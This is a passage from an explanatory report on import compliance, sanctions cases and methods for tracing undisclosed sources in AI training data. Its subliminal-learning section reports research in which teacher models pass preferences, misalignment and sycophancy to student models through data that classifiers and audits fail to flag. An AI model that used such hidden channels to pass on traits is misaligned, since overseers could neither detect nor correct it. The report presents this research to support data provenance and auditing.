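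American imports can fall without loggers cutting fewer trees. In *Tackling Illegal Logging and the Related Trade* (2015), Alison Hoare of the British think tank Chatham House found that illegal wood had not fallen as a share of international trade over the previous decade, despite progress in several importing countries. A major reason was growing Chinese demand. In *Legality Constraints* (2015), Mauro Masiero and colleagues saw signs of a dual market, in which wood with good papers went to countries with strict rules and the rest went elsewhere.

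The evidence that the American and European laws diverted timber to China is weaker than it looks, because China's building boom would have drawn in a lot of timber anyway. But the laws can't control wood that never enters either market. They probably kept some illegal wood out of American and European shops, but did much less to protect forests whose owners could sell elsewhere.

### The cost to small producers

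Governments of exporting countries, notably Indonesia and Malaysia, complain that the Deforestation Regulation will shut out small farmers and forest owners. The cost of mapping land and collecting documents is partly fixed for each supplier. If registering a supplier costs an importer €50, that is five cents a tonne for a plantation that sells 1,000 tonnes a year, but €25 a tonne for a family that sells two. The importer can save money by dropping the family, even if its land is legal.

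The EU replies that importers have the main duty and that small plots face lighter requirements. A plot of up to four hectares needs only one pair of coordinates, which someone can record with a phone. Since the 2025 amendment, small producers in low-risk countries who export their own goods, or sell them directly on the EU market, can file a one-time declaration and give a postal address instead of coordinates.

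The lighter rules help a small forest owner in Sweden more than one in Indonesia, which the EU rates as standard risk. A farmer who sells to a local trader also gains little, since the trader or importer still needs the coordinates. The rules also create an opportunity for fraud, because a large producer could sell its wood under a small neighbour's declaration. The Commission must examine the effect on smallholders and the risk of circumvention in a review due by June 2030.

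## Sanctions and export controls: strict liability and reason to know

An importer that took due care under the Lacey Act can lose its wood, but it doesn't pay a fine. But the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most sanctions programmes, can fine a company that unknowingly bought from a sanctioned country, even if the company checked carefully. This strict liability applies only in civil cases. To send someone to prison, prosecutors must prove a wilful violation.

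### How the Treasury sets a fine

Knowledge still has a large effect on what a company pays. Under OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2017), officials first calculate a base penalty. The D.C. Circuit's *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2017) explains that this depends on the value of the transaction, whether the company reported it voluntarily, and whether the case was "egregious". With the dollar amounts that applied in that case, which have since risen with inflation, the base penalty for one illegal shipment worth $20,000 would be:

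| | The company reported it | The company did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | $10,000 (half the shipment's value) | $25,000 (a scheduled amount) |
| Egregious case | $125,000 (half the legal maximum) | $250,000 (the legal maximum) |

Officials decide whether a case is egregious mainly by whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and whether it was aware of the conduct, according to JD Supra's *Applying OFAC's Sanctions Enforcement*. A buyer who knew of the conduct can face a base penalty at least ten times that of one who didn't.

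Officials then raise or lower the base penalty for other reasons, including the quality of the company's compliance programme. OFAC's May 2019 framework lists five parts of a good programme: senior management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. OFAC doesn't generally require companies to have such a programme, but a company without one can expect to pay more after a violation.

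Strict liability removes the benefit of avoiding questions before a purchase, but not always the benefit of avoiding them afterwards. Suppose a company wonders whether last year's $20,000 shipment was illegal, and there is a 10% chance that OFAC would find out. If the company investigates, confirms the violation and reports it, the base penalty is $10,000. If it never looks, it faces a 10% chance of a $25,000 base penalty, or an expected $2,500. Not looking is the worse choice only if OFAC would treat it as reckless, which would raise the base penalty to $250,000 and the expected penalty to $25,000. Under strict liability, companies therefore still benefit from leaving old records alone unless violations have a fair chance of being detected.

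### The e.l.f. Cosmetics settlement

e.l.f. Cosmetics, based in Oakland, California, bought false-eyelash kits from two suppliers in China. About 80% of the kits contained materials from North Korea. From April 2012 to January 2017 e.l.f. imported 156 shipments of them, worth $4.4 million. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for January 31, 2019* (2019) records that the company's staff did not appear to have known.

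e.l.f. had reviewed its suppliers throughout that time, but the reviews were about quality. Its staff looked at the raw materials and the production process without discovering which country the materials came from. When e.l.f. did find out, in January 2017, it reported itself.

The maximum penalty was $40.8 million. OFAC classed the case as non-egregious and voluntarily disclosed, which made the base penalty half the value of the goods, about $2.2 million. It reduced that by 55%, and e.l.f. paid $996,080. The mitigating factors were the company's lack of actual knowledge, its clean record, its cooperation and the small share of its business involved. The aggravating factors were its size and experience, the possibility that its money had reached the North Korean government, and the "either non-existent or inadequate" compliance programme that had left it unaware of the violations.

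Self-reporting probably reduced e.l.f.'s penalty more than anything else did. If every shipment had been worth the average of roughly $28,400, the base penalty without self-reporting would have been $50,000 per shipment, or $7.8 million in total.

Under a constructive-knowledge rule, e.l.f. might have escaped liability altogether. Clifford Chance's *Can't Make It Up* (2019) recounts that American agencies published an advisory in 2018 describing North Korean links in supply chains and naming some of the companies involved. All of e.l.f.'s shipments came before that advisory. The company could have argued that a reasonable cosmetics buyer in 2012 would not have expected North Korean material in a Chinese eyelash kit.

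After the violations, e.l.f. began auditing the country of origin and made suppliers sign certificates promising to obey US sanctions. It also checked payment records for production materials and read suppliers' bank statements. The bank statements are better evidence than the certificates, because hiding payments to a North Korean workshop takes more effort than signing a false promise.

### Selling through a distributor

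American companies that export through a distributor in another country face a more lenient rule. Under the Iran sanctions, the exporter is liable if it knew or had "reason to know" that the distributor specifically intended to send the goods on to Iran.

Epsilon Electronics, a California wholesaler of car stereos, sent 39 shipments worth about $3.4 million to Asra International, a distributor in Dubai, between 2008 and 2012. When OFAC looked at Asra's public, English-language website in 2011, it found that Asra advertised ten years of experience in the Iranian market and listed dealers only in Iran. Epsilon had copied photographs from the site into a gallery labelled "Iran" on its own website. A freight record from 2008 showed a shipment from Epsilon's address to Asra's affiliate in Tehran.

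OFAC fined Epsilon $4,073,000. Epsilon objected that OFAC hadn't proved its stereos reached Iran. The D.C. Circuit held that OFAC didn't need to prove this, because an exporter commits the violation when it ships goods with reason to know that the distributor intends to send them to Iran. The court also held that it didn't matter whether the stereos had passed through Asra's general stock on the way. It upheld OFAC's findings on the 34 shipments sent before 2012.

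The court held that Epsilon had reason to know what was on its distributor's website, so an exporter should evidently read its distributor's site. But the copied photographs suggest that somebody at Epsilon had seen the site, so the case doesn't settle what would happen to a company that had never visited it. The court also left open whether it is enough to know that a distributor sells *mostly* to Iran. The Hugging Face card for Books3, which described the files as "all of bibliotik", would be similar evidence against a company that downloaded them.

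OFAC had fined Epsilon $1.25 million for the last five shipments, which were worth $35,629 in total. It classed them as egregious because they came after its warning letter to Epsilon. In emails from that period, however, an Asra manager discussed opening a shop in Dubai and worried whether the products could stand the local heat. The emails could have been staged, since Epsilon already knew it was under investigation, but they could equally have been why Epsilon thought the new orders were legal. OFAC had not explained why it disbelieved them, and the court told it to reconsider the five shipments and the whole fine. Epsilon later settled for $1.5 million, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Epsilon vs OFAC*.

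### Companies owned by sanctioned companies

A sanctioned firm can try to trade through a company that appears on no list. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company counts as sanctioned if people or firms on OFAC's main list together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. (The Justice Department used a similar ownership test in its Data Security Program.)

Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ*, a guide by a compliance-data firm, shows how this works through a chain of companies. Listed firms A and B own 35% and 15% of company C, and this combined 50% makes C restricted. C owns half of company D, so D is restricted too, although A and B's combined indirect share of D is only 25%. The rule is based on ownership rather than control, so a company in which a listed firm holds 49% falls outside it even if the listed firm runs that company. A listed owner therefore has a reason to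 sell a friend enough shares to bring its stake below 50%.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of sensitive goods and technology, has tried to adopt the same approach. Foreign firms on its Entity List can't receive controlled goods without a licence, but a listed firm's legally distinct subsidiaries traditionally could. In September 2025 BIS issued an "affiliates rule" that extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. BIS suspended the rule from November 10, 2025, after trade talks with China.

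The suspension was due to last a year, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027, so the rule is not in force in early December 2026. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that during the suspension the restrictions cover only listed firms, including branches and other parts that are not legally separate from them. An exporter may still be breaking the law if a subsidiary it supplies is a front for a listed parent.

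If the affiliates rule returns, an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner but can't determine the size of the owner's stake will again have to get a licence before selling, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. The Deforestation Regulation treats missing coordinates in much the same way.

### Red flags and self-blinding

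Many export restrictions apply only if the exporter has "knowledge", for example of what a customer will do with the goods. The export rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen (15 CFR 772.1). Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. Avoidance can therefore be evidence of awareness under the export rules, whereas it is a separate requirement under *Global-Tech*.

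The definition also treats "reason to know" as a variant of "know". On its face, this makes the phrase narrower in export control than in the Iran rule applied to Epsilon. An Iran case can rest on a website the exporter should have read, but the export definition seems to require some actual awareness.

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, which is attached to the export rules, reduces the difference in practice. It lists red flags, facts that should make an exporter suspicious. Examples include a customer who refuses to explain what a product is for or pays cash for something expensive that buyers normally finance, a freight company named as the final destination, and a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. An exporter that sees a red flag has to look into it, and should hold back the sale or consult BIS if it can't find an innocent explanation. Without a red flag, it can generally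 take the customer's word.

The guidance also tells companies not to "self-blind". A firm may not, for instance, tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods will end up. A policy of avoiding bad news doesn't protect the firm from liability, and BIS will usually treat it as grounds for a heavier penalty.

BIS's list of red flags also helps with exporters who never become suspicious, whom the wilful-blindness test misses. If a small bakery orders sophisticated computers, the exporter can't so easily excuse itself by saying it noticed nothing odd, because BIS has already listed such orders as a warning sign. But smugglers can read the list too, and a competent one will order through a company with a plausible name and stated purpose.

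### The presumption against goods from Xinjiang

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA), which took effect in June 2022, presumes that goods involved forced labour if they were made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region or by a company on the UFLPA Entity List. US customs bans these goods unless the importer can rebut the presumption, according to Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026). The list grew by 43 companies in August 2026, to 187, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

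American officials have long had the power to ban imports made with forced labour. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor* notes that the difficulty of tracing goods to particular facilities limited enforcement, which led to calls to ban goods from whole regions. Independent auditors can't work freely in Xinjiang. Without the presumption that goods from the region are made with forced labour, a government could block the evidence needed to ban its exports by keeping investigators out.

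An importer whose goods customs has stopped can respond in two ways, as McAllister, Akers and colleagues (2026), in *New Compliance Tools*, explain:

- In an applicability review, the importer argues that the law doesn't cover the goods because nothing in them came from Xinjiang or a listed company.
- In an exception review, the importer accepts that the law covers the goods but offers "clear and convincing" evidence that nobody made them with forced labour. This is a higher standard than the more-likely-than-not test used in most civil cases.

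If customs only suspects a link, the importer has 30 days to respond. If customs has already determined that a link exists, it excludes the goods, and the importer has 180 days to protest. Under new guidance that customs issued in June 2026, a shirt importer would need to send purchase orders, invoices, production records and transport documents for each stage from the cotton field to the finished shirt, with translations. McAllister and colleagues warn that sworn statements and redacted records are unlikely to be enough, and that a gap in one supplier's records can cause a whole exception request to fail. Officials may also run isotope tests on the goods.

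The government needs much less evidence to put a company on the list than an importer needs to clear a shipment. Camel Group, a Chinese battery maker, asked to be removed from the list, and officials refused because they had "reasonable cause to believe" it belonged there. The company challenged that standard in the U.S. Court of International Trade, which in 2026 granted part of its motion and denied the rest.

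In early 2026 Customs began counting each import transaction as a separate shipment in its figures on the shipments it stops. Mondaq's *What Happened This Month in International Trade* (2026) reports that this changed the totals significantly. In December 2025 a letter from members of Congress including DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025) put denials since 2022 at over 10,000. By the end of July 2026 the official number was more than 24,300 shipments, worth nearly $1 billion, according to HSToday's *DHS Adds Companies to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List*. Most of that increase must come from the change in counting.

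By the new count, officials detained 17,651 shipments between October 2024 and April 2026 and denied entry to 10,959 (62%). The rest were released or still pending. Release rates are available mainly for the old count. Before 2025, about half of stopped shipments were released, according to Mondaq's *The Impacts of Forced Labor Prevention on US Trade Policy*, but Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) puts the rate for fiscal year 2025 at about 6.5%. That rate may rise as officials decide pending cases.

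Customs doesn't publish how many importers got their goods released by rebutting the presumption and how many by showing that the law didn't apply. Troutman's lawyers say rebuttals rarely succeed, so the presumption probably works much like an outright ban on Xinjiang goods, though importers can still try to show that the law doesn't cover their shipment.

The shipments detained in those 19 months were worth about $295 million, only about 7% of the nearly $4 billion detained since the law took effect, although the period covers two fifths of that time. Recent detentions have evidently involved much cheaper goods. The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *Congressional Inquiry Concerning UFLPA Enforcement* (2026) also reports more than a fourfold drop in stopped shipments between April and August 2025, compared with the previous five months. Importers may have cleaned up their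 supply chains, or officials may have been looking less hard, and it's impossible to tell which from detention figures alone.

### Shell companies and third countries

Ownership rules and lists work only if somebody can find out who is behind a company. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily a customer could set up a company anonymously. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries that create companies for clients. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any. Many countries have tightened their rules since then, but a sanctioned buyer needs only one careless provider and would still have many to choose from even if the average provider were much stricter.

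Processing cotton abroad can hide its origin, as it does with timber. *Laundering Cotton* (Murphy et al., 2021) identified 53 intermediary manufacturers through which Xinjiang cotton could reach more than 100 international brands. In September 2026, members of both parties in the U.S. Congress (2026) warned that processing in third countries still hid the origin of materials, and that hundreds of proposed additions to the company list were awaiting approval. In an earlier letter, members of the U.S. Congress (2024) noted that customs had detained $43 million of textiles, clothing and footwear in roughly the law's first 16 months. American imports of these goods were worth $184 billion in 2022 alone.

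Physical tests give a better idea of how much banned cotton got in than the small amount detained does. In 2024 the testing companies Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir reported finding Xinjiang cotton in 19% of the goods they had examined from American and other retailers. More than half of the goods that tested positive were labelled as containing only US cotton. Both companies sell such tests and so gain from alarming results, but the finding is hard to reconcile with an effective ban.

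After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies used export controls to ban sales to Russia of components it uses in weapons. Olena Bilousova and colleagues estimated in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) that Russia's imports of these "battlefield goods" in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below their level before the restrictions. Many shipments went through sellers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The controls still raised costs for Russian buyers, who had to pay additional middlemen. They worked better for specialised machinery than for common chips, which thousands of distributors resell.

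### Refusing legal business

The fine for processing one illegal payment may be far larger than the fee a bank loses by refusing a legal one. Suppose each payment to a region would earn a bank $50 and has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $100, so the bank does better to refuse, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 such payments would lead to no fine. Investigating each customer might separate the legal payments from the illegal ones, but it would cost more than the $50 fee, so the bank refuses every payment to the region.

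Matteo Crosignani and colleagues measured this kind of over-compliance among American suppliers in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024). After the US government restricted exports to some of a supplier's Chinese customers, the supplier became more likely to end its relationships with other Chinese customers, including ones that faced no restrictions. The study found no sign that suppliers replaced the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries. Some suppliers may have been sensibly preparing for wider restrictions, though the law didn't require them to drop the unrestricted customers.

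Banks have also cut back on cross-border business. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, about half of the responding banking authorities reported a decline in correspondent banking, the arrangements through which a bank in one country makes payments in another. Sanctions were one cause, along with money-laundering rules and low profits. Charities that work in war zones are among the customers affected. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, two thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers. When transfers failed, 42% resorted to carrying cash, which is much harder to trace than a bank transfer.

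## Testing data and models for undisclosed sources

Laboratories used isotope testing to find Xinjiang cotton in goods with American labels, without relying on anyone's paperwork. Text can't be tested this way, but a developer can compare a delivery of data with material it already knows about, and an outsider can look for traces of a dataset in the finished model.

### Known files and near-duplicates

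The simplest check compares files with a list of known ones. A hash function turns each file into a short code, and identical files always produce the same code. A developer with the hashes of every file in Books3 could search a broker's delivery for those files without holding the books, so the method also suits material that is illegal to possess. But changing a single character changes the hash, so the check misses files that a dataset compiler has altered through ordinary cleaning.

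Near-duplicate search tolerates small edits by looking for shared runs of words. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) needed texts that were not in OLMo 2's public training data. They split each candidate into overlapping runs of 13 tokens, searched the whole training corpus for each run, and rejected the candidate if 20% or more of its runs turned up. An earlier benchmark had set the limit at 80%. A text with half its runs in the corpus would be rejected under the 20% limit but accepted under the 80% limit.

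Rewriting the text easily defeats this search. A passage of 100 words contains 88 runs of 13 consecutive words, but seven edits, one at every 13th word, break all of them. The developer also needs a copy of the restricted text to search for. The lab about to buy the stolen Slack archive does not have one, although the company it was stolen from does.

### Classifiers and rare documents

A classifier scores each document by its content, so it can find hazardous material that isn't on any list. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose automated risk scoring as one of their controls on data about dangerous viruses. They warn that the scoring needs a low false-positive rate to avoid blocking legitimate work, but don't specify a rate.

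Suppose that one document in 100,000 is hazardous, so a corpus of a billion documents contains 10,000 hazardous ones, and that a classifier catches 95% of them. The table shows the results at three invented false-positive rates.

| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Hazardous documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | about 10 million | 0.1% |
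| 0.1% | 9,500 | about 1 million | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | about 100,000 | 8.7% |

A developer that only wants to clean its corpus might accept even the results in the first row. Deleting everything flagged would remove 1% of its documents, probably mostly legitimate virology and medicine, and leave 500 hazardous ones. The first row is useless to a developer that wants to confront a supplier, because one person spending a minute on each document would need more than 80 years of full-time work to check all the flags.

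The same classifier's flags are much more likely to be correct on a suspicious delivery. If one document in 100 is hazardous, about half the flags are correct at a 1% false-positive rate. Knowing something about the supplier therefore makes a content test more informative.

### Was this text in the training set?

Once a developer has trained a model, outsiders usually can't see the data. Membership inference tries to establish from the model's behaviour whether a particular text was in the training set. It relies on models tending to predict text they have trained on a little better than other text. The basic statistic is the loss, the model's average surprise at each token:

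loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the earlier ones. The test reports a match if the loss is below a threshold. Because a nursery rhyme is easy for any model to predict, better versions adjust for how predictable the text is. One version, Zlib, compares the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

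Researchers often score these tests by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Several early studies reported about 0.8, but they took their training texts from before the model's cutoff date and their unseen texts from after it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains that newer articles mention newer events, so a test can separate the two groups without detecting any training. *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts that Duan and colleagues compared training and unseen texts from the same corpus, the Pile, in 2024 and found performance barely above chance.

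Earlier membership inference tests might have been too weak, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest available. They trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on different subsets of a web corpus to compare how models behave with and without a given text. When a model went through its data once, as is common in pretraining, the AUC never reached 0.7. Repetition made detection easier, and for one small model the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained twice on half the data. An outsider can't retrain a commercial model hundreds of times, and tests that need less computation will probably do worse in similar conditions.

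Shi and colleagues ran 18 tests that need less computation on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They matched texts the models had trained on with unseen texts for vocabulary and, where they could, for date and quality. They confirmed that a classifier with no access to the model could not tell the two groups apart. The best AUC was 0.68. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen texts, the best test that needs no labelled examples caught 28% of training texts overall. On pretraining data, no such test caught more than 17%.

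The exception was purpose-built maths data. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Shi and colleagues detected up to 97% of the training examples at the same false-positive rate with the 13-billion-parameter model. Repetition doesn't seem to explain the high detection rate, and maths text from the web was about as hard to detect as other data. A vendor that writes maths exercises may therefore have a fair chance of detecting their use, but a forum owner has little chance of detecting the use of forum text.

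A positive test result is weak evidence that a text was in a model's pretraining data. If a test flags 17% of training texts and 5% of others, a positive result multiplies the odds that the text was used by 3.4. That would raise an owner's estimate of the probability of use from 50% to 77%, or from 10% to 27%.

Even that calculation assumes that the 5% applies to the model in dispute. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can establish that it does for a commercial model. The relevant false-positive rate is the chance that the same model would still have produced a match if it had been trained without the text. To measure it, the text's owner would have to know the rest of the training data and retrain the model, probably many times. The 5% that Shi and colleagues set on OLMo 2 applies only to that model and the texts they chose.

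A defendant could demonstrate this objection to a jury. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine an auditor presenting a match in court. They found that the tests often flag unseen examples that resemble a training example, so the accused company could run the auditor's test on such examples and show the jury the false matches. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, had already urged researchers to report how many training examples a test catches when it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of other examples, a much stricter limit than 5%.

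### Was this collection in the training set?

Dataset inference combines many weak results into a stronger one. Suppose a publisher runs the test just described on 1,000 articles. About 170 should match if the model trained on them, and about 50 if it didn't. If the articles are independent, chance would rarely move the count of 50 by more than 15 or so, so 170 matches would be overwhelming evidence that the model trained on them.

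This result depends on whether 50 is the right number of matches to expect from a model that didn't train on the articles. If the publisher's plain house style makes 17% of its articles match whether or not the model trained on them, 170 matches in 1,000 articles are not evidence of training. Testing more articles doesn't correct the expected number, and makes the publisher more confident in the wrong answer.

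Maini and colleagues proposed comparing published work with the author's unpublished drafts, which the developer can't have used. Zhang and colleagues object that final versions differ from drafts in quality, and that publication changes the rest of the internet. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign the real name a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews and fan pages.

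Some newer methods need less access. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect dataset and measures how much its answers change, since the change tends to be larger for data the model has already trained on. The method works with text output alone but still needs a fair comparison set. The paper reports high detection rates at a 5% false positive rate.

### Canaries, watermarks and decoys

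An owner who plans ahead can create the comparison set. A canary is a random string that the owner adds to a document before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that attaches a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, the publisher ranks all billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model never saw the real number, that number is just one of a billion equally likely choices. The chance that it lands in the top k is at most

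k / 1,000,000,000.

A place in the top 1,000 would therefore have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being a false match, and the publisher doesn't need to know anything about the training data. But the test works only if the publisher chose the number at random and nobody else has repeated it. Depositing the number with a third party before publication would be sensible, since a developer could otherwise suggest that the publisher picked it afterwards.

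A watermark spreads the signal through the wording. The software that generates the text secretly divides its vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens (words or parts of words) and favours the green ones. Zhang and colleagues describe a passage with 28 green tokens, where ordinary writing would have about 9. That would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten trillion passages. A model trained on watermarked text also tends to use more green tokens. Researchers have detected this when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, but a single publisher rarely supplies 5% of a pretraining corpus.

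Biologists can mark genetic data too, for instance by choosing between DNA spellings that produce the same protein. Bloomfield and colleagues report that keeping such a mark intact through edits and laboratory work is currently difficult. They also want marks that an enemy can't easily plant to frame someone else. In addition, they suggest decoys, which are false records that look real, such as a protein structure that could never fold. Decoys have to be designed carefully so that honest researchers don't waste months on them.

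These marks probably survive rewriting to different degrees. A paraphrase would drop a random number, as would any cleaning step that removes hidden text. A thorough paraphrase also replaces most of the word choices that make up a watermark. A decoy is more likely to survive because the false information is the content, so a vendor who rewords a fictitious support ticket may keep the fictitious fault in it. But a decoy is weaker evidence if another website repeats the invented fact, because the model could have learned it there.

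Owners who planted no marker text in their data can try to make the model reproduce their text. Zhang and colleagues accept a reproduced passage as sound evidence of training if it is long and unusual and the prompt is short, because a model is very unlikely to produce such a passage by chance. Failure to extract a passage is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, since models never reproduce most of their training text word for word.

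### Records of the training run

A developer that wants to prove what it trained on can keep a "training transcript" and give it to an auditor. The transcript consists of the data, the code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this approach proof-of-training-data. The developer also has to fix the order of the data and the starting random numbers so that someone else can repeat the run.

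The auditor can then start from one checkpoint, train on the data that supposedly came next, and see whether the result matches the following checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the auditor would check a sample. If 10 of 1,000 segments are false, checking 50 at random takes 5% of the original compute and has about a 40% chance of catching at least one. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) adds that the auditor must also check the first checkpoint, because a developer could train on a private dataset beforehand and start the record afterwards.

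This arrangement gives the auditor the developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor is trustworthy and leave protecting those secrets to future work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) expects developers to refuse to reveal their data and model weights, so it examines ways to verify a training run without giving the auditor direct access to them.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend logging who accessed or changed a dataset before training, with cryptographic signatures that expose later tampering. Every tool that handles the data has to support this logging, and institutions often resist the extra work.

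Neither kind of record establishes where the data originally came from, and a signature protects an entry from alteration whether or not the entry is true. If a broker delivers stolen emails as licensed ones, the log will record the delivery with the false label, and the transcript will correctly show that the model trained on those emails.

### Traits with no visible source

The checks described so far rely on signs in the data that a person could recognise, at least in principle. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case, which they called subliminal learning, where the data seemed to contain no such signs.

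Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. For most animals, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than a control student did when asked for its own. The effect was larger for politicians. One student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

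A classifier trained to distinguish numbers generated by a model with a preference for pandas from control numbers reached an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. The effect is not limited to harmless preferences, since Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour.

The effect has conditions, and researchers disagree about some of them.

- **A shared starting model helps a great deal.** Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a typical rise of 35 percentage points. Between two different architectures it happened in 14% of runs, with a typical rise of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer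 at all from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student.
- **The training method may matter.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, saw the effect when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common way to save money, but not when they updated all of its weights. Tang and colleagues did find it with all weights updated, though in a much smaller model.
- **The prompt can switch it off.** In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in 13% with no instructions. The untrained model's rate was 9%.
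- **Some models seem immune.** Van der Weijden and colleagues saw almost no effect in Ministral, a French model, and can't yet explain why.

The most likely danger for a developer is therefore a vendor that generates its data with the same model the developer is about to fine-tune. This could plausibly happen with a popular open-weight model. The models in these experiments mostly passed on preferences and dispositions, so the results give little reason to think that a virus protocol could be passed on through a list of numbers.

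The data can still hold a detectable trace. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the written instruction that would make a model most likely to produce a given set of numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered instruction named the right animal. Their method needs the model as well as the data, and it was less reliable when they had altered the teacher's internal workings instead of instructing it in words.

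Other traits are harder to catch. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained student models on a flattering teacher model's outputs while excluding the words that signal agreement or correction. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree with false statements, and four audits missed it. Madl concludes that for behaviour of this kind, developers have to control where the training data comes from, since checks on the finished model may find nothing. A buyer of synthetic data should at least learn which model generated it and what instructions that model had, because reading the data won't reveal either.

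### What a result can prove

A classifier's flag or a membership match raises enough suspicion to justify questioning a supplier, holding back a dataset or, in a lawsuit, asking the court for the developer's training records. It probably shouldn't win the case on its own, because the data's owner can't state a reliable false-positive rate.

A high-ranking canary or a long verbatim passage can support a civil claim, because the copyright owner only has to show that copying is more likely than not. But neither result shows whether the developer used a bought copy or a pirated one, which mattered in *Bartz*. An owner can reduce this problem by putting a different canary in each licensed copy. If the canary from the copy sold to one broker ranks high, the owner can investigate that broker first.

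To prove a criminal charge, prosecutors usually have to show beyond reasonable doubt what the accused knew, and no test on a model measures that. They would still need messages, invoices or witnesses. A developer's own tests could supply some of that evidence, since a report that a delivery matches a list of stolen files would show what the developer's staff knew.

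## Hazardous and prohibited training data: the rules and the evidence

A match with a list of known files is most serious when merely possessing the files is a crime, which is true of very little data. Most prohibitions apply to what someone does with data, and much of the data that could make a model dangerous is legal to own, publish and train on.

### Data that is already unlawful

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), with no exception for training a model. Someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them has a defence, but it doesn't cover a developer that finds hundreds in a corpus.

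Whether the EU's ban on scraping faces applies depends on how and why the pictures were collected. Article 5 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, forbids selling or using AI systems that build or expand facial-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban doesn't cover a developer that gathers the same pictures to train a model that generates imaginary faces, though privacy law still applies. A buyer can't tell from a broker's folder of portraits how or why they were collected.

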